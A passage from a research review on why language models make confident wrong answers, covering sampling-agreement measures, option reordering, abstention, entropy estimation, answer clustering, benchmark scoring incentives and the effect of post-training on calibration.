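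More of GPT-6.1-sol's errors persisted when the options were reordered. At low reasoning effort, it chose the same content in all eight orders on 80.9% of the questions, and 21.5% of those choices were wrong. That is about 296 questions, or roughly 61% of the 485 it got wrong in the original order. A similar calculation for GLM-5.3-Flash gives only 14%, and its answers varied a lot even when the order stayed the same. Most of a current model's errors can therefore be confident under a strict test, but this isn't a general property of forced choice.

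Unanimous errors remained even with better accuracy. The two Jev versions were right about 86% of the time on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The published rates imply that one version made 35 errors in the original order and 23 unanimous errors across the eight orders, while the other made 36 and 21.

Ding ran a smaller test of the same kind on 48 science questions. After two random reorderings of the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across the orders on 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models picked option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. The sample is too small to establish the size of the effect, but some of the agreement behind the 71% figure probably comes from the position of the options.

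### Stable errors and unstable answers

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether repeated votes give any warning of an error. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), the more pessimistic of the two, examines documents that give a familiar word a special meaning. In one distribution contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

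Most of the sampling tests used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave one greedy answer to each of 761 four-option questions without seeing the definitions, and 229 of these answers were wrong. Wu and Xiao then drew ten samples per question at temperature 1. All ten repeated the wrong answer on 93 of the 229 questions (41%), and a wrong option won the majority vote on 142 (62%). Most of these errors therefore count as stable only under the majority-vote cut-off.

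On a subset of 456 questions, vote entropy and stated confidence separated wrong from right answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.616 and 0.617. Both did worse on familiar words with a new meaning, where vote entropy scored 0.557 and stated confidence 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. These words also produced the most errors, with DeepSeek getting 44% of them wrong, compared with 25% for made-up words and 15% for words in their usual sense. Unlike a made-up word, a redefined one gives no sign that its meaning is unfamiliar.

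Wu and Xiao also compared confidence with and without an explanation of the term, but only for the confidence score that Jev reports. With the explanation, the score's AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.815 on the invented vocabularies and from 0.636 to 0.868 on contracts. This doesn't show that vote entropy would improve in the same way. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the increase doesn't quite show that Jev became better at judging its own answers.

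Language models drafted most of the questions and their answer keys, which is a weakness. One author checked 27 questions, chosen partly because two models had disagreed about the keys, and classed 14 as invalid or poorly supported. With those 14 removed, the count of stable errors was 93 of 229, but most of the other keys remain unchecked.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *When Models Hesitate*, a workshop paper at ACL, a major conference on language processing, they conclude that unstable answers reliably predict errors. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and drew five samples for each at temperature 0.7. Answers were wrong 9.5% of the time when all five agreed and 61.6% of the time when any differed.

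The share of errors made with perfect agreement is nevertheless very similar in the two papers. Arana and colleagues found perfect agreement in 40 of 101 errors (40%), compared with 41% for DeepSeek. The AUROCs are also close on forced-choice questions alone. The workshop paper's tasks included maths problems and instructions such as listing three colours in a given format. Entropy separated right from wrong almost perfectly on the formatting tasks, with an AUROC of 0.963, but reached only 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, which is the upper end of Wu and Xiao's 95% interval for vote entropy (0.579 to 0.656).

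The remaining difference could come from the choice of questions. Arana and colleagues sampled an ordinary exam benchmark, MMLU, while Wu and Xiao wrote questions whose answers depend on information the model doesn't have. The signals Wu and Xiao tested had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on made-up words and words in their usual sense. Both studies suggest that disagreement among votes is a real but fairly weak sign of error in forced choice.

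The workshop paper doesn't give the share of confident errors for multiple choice alone, but its accuracy figures imply 59 wrong answers in multiple choice, 12 in maths and 30 in the formatting tasks. The paper reports that wrong answers in the formatting tasks clustered at high entropy. If none of the formatting errors was unanimous, 28 to 40 of the 59 multiple-choice errors (47% to 68%) were unanimous.

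### Reasoning before choosing

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how a model's confidence changes when it writes out its reasoning before picking an option. They gave the MMLU questions to seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, once asking for only a letter and once asking the model to think step by step first. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

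Accuracy and confidence both rose with reasoning for all seven models. Confidence rose more for wrong choices than for right ones. Some of that difference could be a ceiling effect, since right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. But calibration also got worse for every model on the questions where it chose the same option with and without reasoning. On those questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Across all questions, GPT-4o's calibration improved slightly because reasoning also corrected some of its answers.

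The paper suggests that reasoning before answering raises the probability of the final letter. Several sentences that argue for an option make its letter likely to come next, whether or not the argument is sound. In one example, the model must choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning wrongly lists bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) as a symptom, but it then correctly picks bradycardia as the non-symptom. Although the reasoning contradicted this answer, its probability was about ten percentage points higher than when the model answered directly.

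Fu and colleagues report that confident wrong answers clearly outnumber unconfident ones, especially with reasoning, but they don't give a count. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 mini suggest that reasoning can have the opposite effect. Asking the model to reason lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, and the calculated share of errors with high agreement from 48% to 39%.

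The two measures capture different things, which probably explains the conflict. The probability of a letter at the end of one chain of reasoning measures how strongly that chain supports the letter. Repeated samples produce new chains, and if these lead to different options, the votes will split even when every chain ends with a near-certain letter. For example, if a model's reasoning leads to A in half of its samples and to C in the other half, its vote entropy is one bit, even if it gives the final letter a probability of 0.99 each time. After reasoning, votes should therefore be the better guide to whether the model has settled on an answer.

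The seven models in the 2025 study reasoned only when the prompt told them to. Many newer models are trained to reason before they answer, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. The Claude models in Ding's follow-up reason internally, and Opus 4.7 still had high agreement on about three-quarters of its errors, so models can make confident errors even when they reason internally. The follow-up had no matching test with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the model more certain of its errors.

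### Letting the model decline

Some forced-choice errors occur only because the model isn't allowed to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions in two rounds. They took the questions from SimpleQA and had another model write three wrong options for each. In the first round, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options. In the second, it could also decline to answer by choosing a fifth.

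| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 63.7% | 36.3% | not possible |
| Declining allowed | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

Wrong answers fell by 63%, from 363 to 134, but right answers also fell by more than half. Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o still answered was 69.1%, only about five percentage points higher than before. In addition to the new option, the second prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The experiment therefore can't show how often GPT-4o would have declined without that encouragement.

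The option probabilities from the first round predicted accuracy much better than GPT-4o's decisions to decline. They separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure holds for these 1,000 questions, withholding the 566 answers with the lowest probabilities would have left at least 80% of the remaining answers correct. GPT-4o's decisions did follow its confidence to some extent, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its adjusted probability was about 77%.

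That adjustment was large, as the researchers had to rescale the probabilities with a temperature of 4.1 to match GPT-4o's accuracy. With only two options, this turns a raw probability of 0.999 into 0.84. The raw probabilities were far too high, but their order was still informative. Sampling only a handful of votes loses much of that order, because an option with a probability of 0.95 wins all of five samples 77% of the time and one with 0.999 nearly always does. This may partly explain why the AUROC here is so much higher than the 0.62 to 0.66 for vote entropy. The questions were also easier in one respect, since one of the three wrong options was unrelated to the right answer.

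Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal signal directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They compared the model's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added the difference to its activations on new ones. Pushing towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of the questions, and pushing towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the intervention affected how often the model answered much more than how often its answers were right.

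### Removing the right option

A list of options can also lack a right answer, for example because a user or a search system supplied a bad list. Kim and Jung (2026) tested this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* by deleting the correct option from 1,118 maths questions in MMLU-Pro. The models could choose a remaining option or decline. In the prompt, the researchers told them to decline if no option was valid, and explained that a wrong choice would lose a point while declining would carry no penalty.

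All nine models still sometimes chose an invalid option, from 9.9% of responses for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When Kim and Jung counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run before they deleted the right option, GPT-5 chose an invalid option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1 nano 45.5%.

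The instructions affected how often models chose invalid options more than the size of the penalty did. When the prompt mentioned that there might be no valid option, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid one on 9.1% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 31.2% when the prompt described only the scoring. Doubling or halving the penalty made little difference for any of the six models tested this way. In a smaller test on 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose an invalid option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in maths.

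Kim and Jung didn't measure how certain the models were, so these wrong choices can't be counted as confident errors. But the results give less reason to assume that a model believes the option it picks. A model that has repeatedly found the right answer to a problem will sometimes select a wrong one when the right one is no longer among the options, and a monitor that receives only the chosen letter can't distinguish that choice from a genuine answer.

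## How can most errors be confident when low entropy usually signals a right answer?

Arana and colleagues found that only 9.5% of unanimous answers were wrong, yet those errors made up 40% of all wrong answers. The percentages differ because the same 40 errors are a share of about 420 unanimous answers in the first case and of 101 wrong answers in the second.

### Two rates with different denominators

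In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Of the right answers, 760 have low entropy, and so do 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 760 | 120 | 880 | 13.6% |
| Higher entropy | 40 | 80 | 120 | 66.7% |
| All questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

The share of errors that are confident comes from the "Wrong" column: 120 of 200, or 60%. The error rate among low-entropy answers comes from the first row: 120 of 880, or 13.6%. Bayes' rule connects them:

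P(low | wrong) = P(wrong | low) × P(low) / P(wrong) = 0.136 × 0.88 / 0.2 = 0.6

Higher-entropy answers are 4.9 times as likely to be wrong, so low entropy is a useful signal of a right answer. But the low-entropy group is 7.3 times as large, so it contains most of the errors. Most errors are confident whenever the ratio of the group sizes is larger than the ratio of the error rates.

Confusing the two rates can mislead in either direction. Someone who hears that 60% of errors are confident may think that a confident answer is probably wrong, when about 86% of confident answers are right. Hearing only that 13.6% of confident answers are wrong may lead someone to expect an uncertainty monitor to catch most errors, but it misses the 60% that are confident.

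### Good calibration doesn't prevent it

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 900 answers with 95% confidence and 100 with 50% confidence. The expected errors are 45 in the first group and 50 in the second, so 47% of the errors are confident. If the model improves and gives 960 answers with 95% confidence and 40 with 50%, the expected errors are 48 and 20. The confident share rises to 71%, although the model is still perfectly calibrated.

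In this example, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.2% and errors fell from 95 to 68. The share of errors that were confident went up because the model became sure of more answers, which removed many hesitant errors and added a few confident ones. This is one reason the share tends to rise with accuracy, as it did in the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested. A higher share therefore doesn't prove that a model has become more overconfident or makes more errors.

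The share of errors that are confident doesn't have to rise. If the 900 confident answers in the first version had carried 99% confidence and been 99% accurate, only 9 of 59 expected errors (15%) would have been confident. Real models are also far from perfectly calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that repeated answers agreed much more often than they were right, and such overconfidence increases that share.

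### What a few samples can show

Both rates depend on how many samples the researcher draws. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, all five samples repeat it 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and all ten repeat it 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Drawing five samples instead of ten would therefore make the number of these errors counted as confident about three times higher, even though the model is the same.

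Right answers also drop out of the unanimous group as the number of samples grows, but more slowly than wrong ones if the model gives them with higher probability. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, assumes 800 questions on which the model gives the right answer with probability 0.95, and 200 on which it gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8.

| Samples | Unanimous right answers | Unanimous wrong answers | Share of errors that are unanimous | Error rate among unanimous answers |
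|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 619 | 66 | 33% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 479 | 21 | 11% | 4.3% |

Drawing more samples lowers both rates, but a monitor that accepts only unanimous answers would now withhold 321 right answers instead of 181.

A few matching answers are also weak evidence that a model answers a particular question consistently. Five matching answers are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that gives that answer only 55% of the time. The lowest compatible rate rises to 74% for ten matching answers and 94% for fifty.

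### Correcting for unseen answers

The plug-in estimate, which calculates entropy directly from the observed shares, is too low on average because it gives no probability to meanings missing from the sample. In a simulation in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), the symbols missing from a sample of 1,000 had a combined probability of only 4.7%, but they caused most of the underestimate.

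In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They treated the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the usual ten samples underestimated it on average. The estimation errors were largest on biomedical questions, many of which have several acceptable answers.

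Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch. One of their solutions starts with sample coverage, which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) defines as the total probability of the categories that appear in the sample. If f₁ meanings appear exactly once among n samples, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is C = 1 − f₁/n. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share p by C and computes

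H = −Σ Cp log(Cp) / [1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability Cp appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings, to account for similar ones that the sample missed. If five answers split 3–1–1, two meanings appear only once, so C is 0.6. The adjusted shares are then 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12, and the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.49.

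When all the samples agree, no meaning appears exactly once (unless there is only one sample), so C is 1 and the correction leaves H at 0, even if the shared answer is wrong.

McCabe and colleagues also developed a hybrid method that uses graded similarities between answers to estimate how many meanings exist. For Mistral 7B on the biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 with the plug-in estimate to 1.31 with Chao–Shen and 0.73 with the hybrid. The hybrid can give a positive entropy even when the program puts every answer in one cluster, but this doesn't always help find errors. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested the hybrid on GPT-5.4 with seven question sets. Its AUROC was within about 0.01 of that of plain semantic entropy on six sets and slightly lower on the seventh, which had only 30 questions.

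McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, also found that better entropy estimates improve error detection only slightly. Their method estimates the unseen probability by finding a value that stays the same when put into a formula for the expected unseen probability. In simulations with ten draws from more than ten equally likely categories, it reduced the typical estimation error from 1.39 to 0.49. But in detecting wrong answers from five language models, SENECA and four other alternatives to ordinary semantic entropy had almost identical average AUROCs, only modestly above those of ordinary semantic entropy. McCabe and Huang point out that detecting errors is a ranking task, so an estimator can get closer to the true entropies without ranking the questions any better. When all samples agree, SENECA gives the same result as the plug-in estimate.

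A Bayesian estimate of entropy can be above zero even when every sample agrees. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) begin with a belief about how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, based on 200 training questions, and update it with each sample. In the simplest case, with two possible meanings and a uniform prior, their formula gives an expected entropy of 0.35 after five matching answers and 0.25 after ten. This alone wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, since every question with five matching answers would get the same 0.35.

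To tell such questions apart, the method also uses the probability of the sampled text. If the model gave that text a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together can have at most 0.1. The method then draws more samples for questions where its estimate is still imprecise. Ciosek and colleagues matched the original method's AUROC with 59% as many samples. The advantage was greatest with small samples. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, the method raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.768 with two samples and from 0.775 to 0.792 with five.

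Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use text probabilities differently, to account for answers that weren't sampled. They describe two cases in which the sampled answers have the same relative probabilities, and hence the same semantic entropy, but the unsampled answers have a total probability of 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. Their measure is 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 in the second. Unsampled answers can repeat a sampled meaning in new words, so a high total probability for them doesn't prove that the model would give answers with other meanings.

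All these corrections can help identify errors that look confident only because the sample was small. But if a model gives a false answer with probability close to 1, its true entropy is close to 0, so even an accurate estimate will be low.

### Temperature and cut-off

Lowering the temperature makes more errors look confident, as the earlier two-token example showed. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models produced even more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, the proportion of HotpotQA questions with a single meaning cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose.

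AUROC can stay about the same while the share of confident errors changes. It depends only on how answers rank against each other, and that ranking can stay similar while right and wrong answers move into the low-entropy group together. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.816, 0.826 and 0.821 for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, but these similar scores are not evidence that the share of confident errors was also stable.

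Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's samples agree more, but it usually doesn't change the reported probability of any given answer. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface and similar systems usually return token probabilities calculated at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling.

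Another setting, top-p, limits each draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9, a one-word answer with a probability of 0.92 will appear in every sample, even at temperature 1. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used 0.9, while Tan and colleagues used 1, which excludes nothing. Two studies with the same temperature can therefore allow different amounts of variation.

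The cut-off for calling an error confident can matter even more than these settings. When a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, all ten samples give that answer 11% of the time, at least nine do 38% of the time, and at least eight do 68% of the time. A researcher could classify most or few of these errors as confident from the same samples, depending on the cut-off.

### Errors in grouping answers

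Clustering mistakes also change the share of errors that are confident. Splitting equivalent answers lowers it, and merging different ones raises it. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found both problems in standard tools. Entailment models gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. A general-purpose embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

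Hoche and colleagues then trained a comparison model to place correct answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. When this model grouped the answers, semantic entropy's average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and question sets. The new model also correctly groups identical false answers, so a repeated error still has low entropy.

Pawar and colleagues may have overestimated how often some errors are confident, because their method could group different answers together. Among questions with hallucinated answers, the proportion whose samples formed a single cluster ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia questions to 99% for summaries of invented financial texts. They grouped answers by embedding similarity, with a threshold chosen separately for each question set, and had deliberately filled the financial texts with similar names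 and figures. Two summaries that differ in one name or amount could easily end up in the same cluster.

Their AUROC results support this suspicion. For GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.492, while a measure that uses the graded similarities without clustering scored 0.750. The clustering must therefore have discarded informative differences between the samples, though these could have been in wording as well as in facts. The 99% is best read as the share of hallucinations that this clustering method couldn't distinguish from consistent answers, which may be much higher than the share the model actually repeated across samples.

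### What a report of the share must state

A percentage of confident errors can be interpreted only if the report gives:

- the model and version, the questions, and whether the model could decline to answer
- the measure of certainty and the exact cut-off, including whether one dissenting sample is allowed
- the number of samples, the temperature, and any limit on which tokens the program could draw
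- the method for grouping answers, its threshold, and how often it agreed with human judgement
- which answer the researchers marked (the greedy answer, a separate low-temperature answer or the most common sample), how they marked it, and what they did with refusals
- the number of right and wrong answers on each side of the cut-off.

The four counts in the last item let a reader calculate both rates and see how precise they are. A share of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if it comes from 200 errors, and about 21 points if it comes from 20.

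## What in training and prompting makes models certain of wrong answers?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A measure of agreement between attempts would not count these errors as confident, because the answer changed every time. An explanation of confident errors has to cover both why a model answers instead of declining and why it repeats the same wrong answer.

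Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their theory mainly explains the guessing. The repetition also has causes in post-training, in falsehoods and misleading patterns in the training text, and in the prompt.

### Facts that appear once

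Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false answers even if every training text is true.

The proof uses the model as a classifier. Suppose a subject has |V| valid texts and |E| plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of its test consists of true texts from the training distribution, and half of random falsehoods. The model's own rate of false output then satisfies

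error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. The factor of 2 comes from the even split. A falsehood that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and makes few spelling errors. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, however, the model has no pattern to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it often misclassifies dates and must sometimes produce false ones.

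The proof uses the Good–Turing idea from the previous section to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once indicates how likely the model is to be asked about a fact that never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers on at least 20% of them. Models rarely get countries' capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

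*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports controlled simulations in which the rate of false output rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, halved the false output in some cases but made the models less well calibrated.

This part of the theory explains why models give wrong answers, but not why they are confident in them. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Ten sampled answers would then all be different 88% of the time, and an uncertainty monitor would flag the question.

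### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

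p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L), a threshold that the paper calls t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The researchers reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

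These results show what the tests reward, but measuring how much of the guessing in current models comes from those rewards would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

"Confident" in this argument mostly means that the model states a guess without hedging, and that guess can still change from one sample to the next. But scoring by accuracy also favours giving the same answer every time, which the proof about declining to answer doesn't cover. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²), while one that always gives the first is right 40% of the time. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore pushes the model towards a single answer. Once the model always gives that answer, its semantic entropy is zero, even though the answer is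 wrong 60% of the time.

### Errors that survive a second answer

The *Nature* paper also tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they aren't, the system replies "I don't know". The published scores imply the following error rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check | Share of errors that remain |
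|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | About 1/3 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | About 1/3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | About 1/3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | About 2/3 |

An error remains when the second answer agrees with the first, so these shares are a rough measure of how often the models repeat their mistakes. Comparing two answers is a much weaker test than comparing fifteen, and the models may have judged some different answers to be consistent. Claude declined about a third of the questions even without the check, compared with 7% or less for the others. It may have declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied, leaving a higher proportion of repeated errors among the rest.

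The check made all four models less accurate. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it, even though it removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors.

### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy called an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in each test question. For example, if declining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer when a right answer earns 1.

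With open rubrics, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. The models also declined more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But without the check, all four had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a threshold of 0.75, a negative score means that a model got fewer than 75% of the questions it answered right.

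*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models follow such rules. The main test used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

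With the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the share of declined questions, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the share fell by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, for example by declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

A model that abstains about equally often at every threshold may still be following the rule. If its estimated chance of being right were below 0.5 on nearly every question, it should decline at all three thresholds that Moon compared. To test this, Moon showed the models their own answers with a stated probability of being correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.037. Some models' choices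 seemed to depend on their own assessment as well as the stated probability, so the result doesn't isolate one cause.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In one of Moon's tests, a program adjusted the model's P(True) score to match its accuracy on labelled questions, then released an answer only if the adjusted score exceeded the threshold. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5 but not at 0.75. When the labelled questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, the program did worse than the prompt at 0.75.

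The main test covered small models and some exploratory tests went up to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier systems, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* study. Even a model that followed the threshold perfectly would still make many confident errors. If its estimated chance of being right is 0.95 for a false answer, it would give that answer at a threshold of 0.9.

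### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often answers are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how this can lead to calibration over whole answers, even though training scores only single tokens. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Like Wang and colleagues, they used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

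The explanation depends on the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Treating each question as a choice between two answers, the average loss is

−(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. The model would therefore improve with a simple change that reduced the probability of every wording of the top answer on such questions. Pretraining should find improvements that are easy to learn, so a well-trained base model should have few of them left. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is possible, but gives only partial proofs that training finds such improvements.

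The change is easy to learn only if the model can estimate its spread of answers before it writes the first token. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a maths problem solved in several steps, because the final answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers a Qwen2.5 base model would give. The models whose answers the add-on predicted well were also well calibrated.

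In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration had no clear link to accuracy.

As the previous section showed, a calibrated model can still make confident errors. Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so a model could repeat the same myth with near certainty on a few of them and still be calibrated overall if it were right slightly more often than its confidence suggested on the rest.

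### What post-training and reasoning change

The argument about the loss no longer applies when developers train a model to maximise a reward or to prefer one answer over another. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained in these ways were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and one with a further stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

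*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in versions of Qwen3-4B trained in different ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning left the model well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was a random wrong option in some tasks and an empty string in others, so these pairs don't closely resemble the human preference data that chatbot developers often use.

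In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to count confident errors before and after post-training. They called an answer confident when the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Confident answers that were wrong: base | Tuned | Errors that were confident: base | Tuned |
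|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 1.0% | 16.5% |

When the base models gave an answer with confidence above 0.95, they were wrong less than 5% of the time, as good calibration requires. The tuned models were wrong between a tenth and a quarter of the time at that confidence. Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each of the tuned models' confident errors, and in 68.4% of cases all ten repeated the same false answer.

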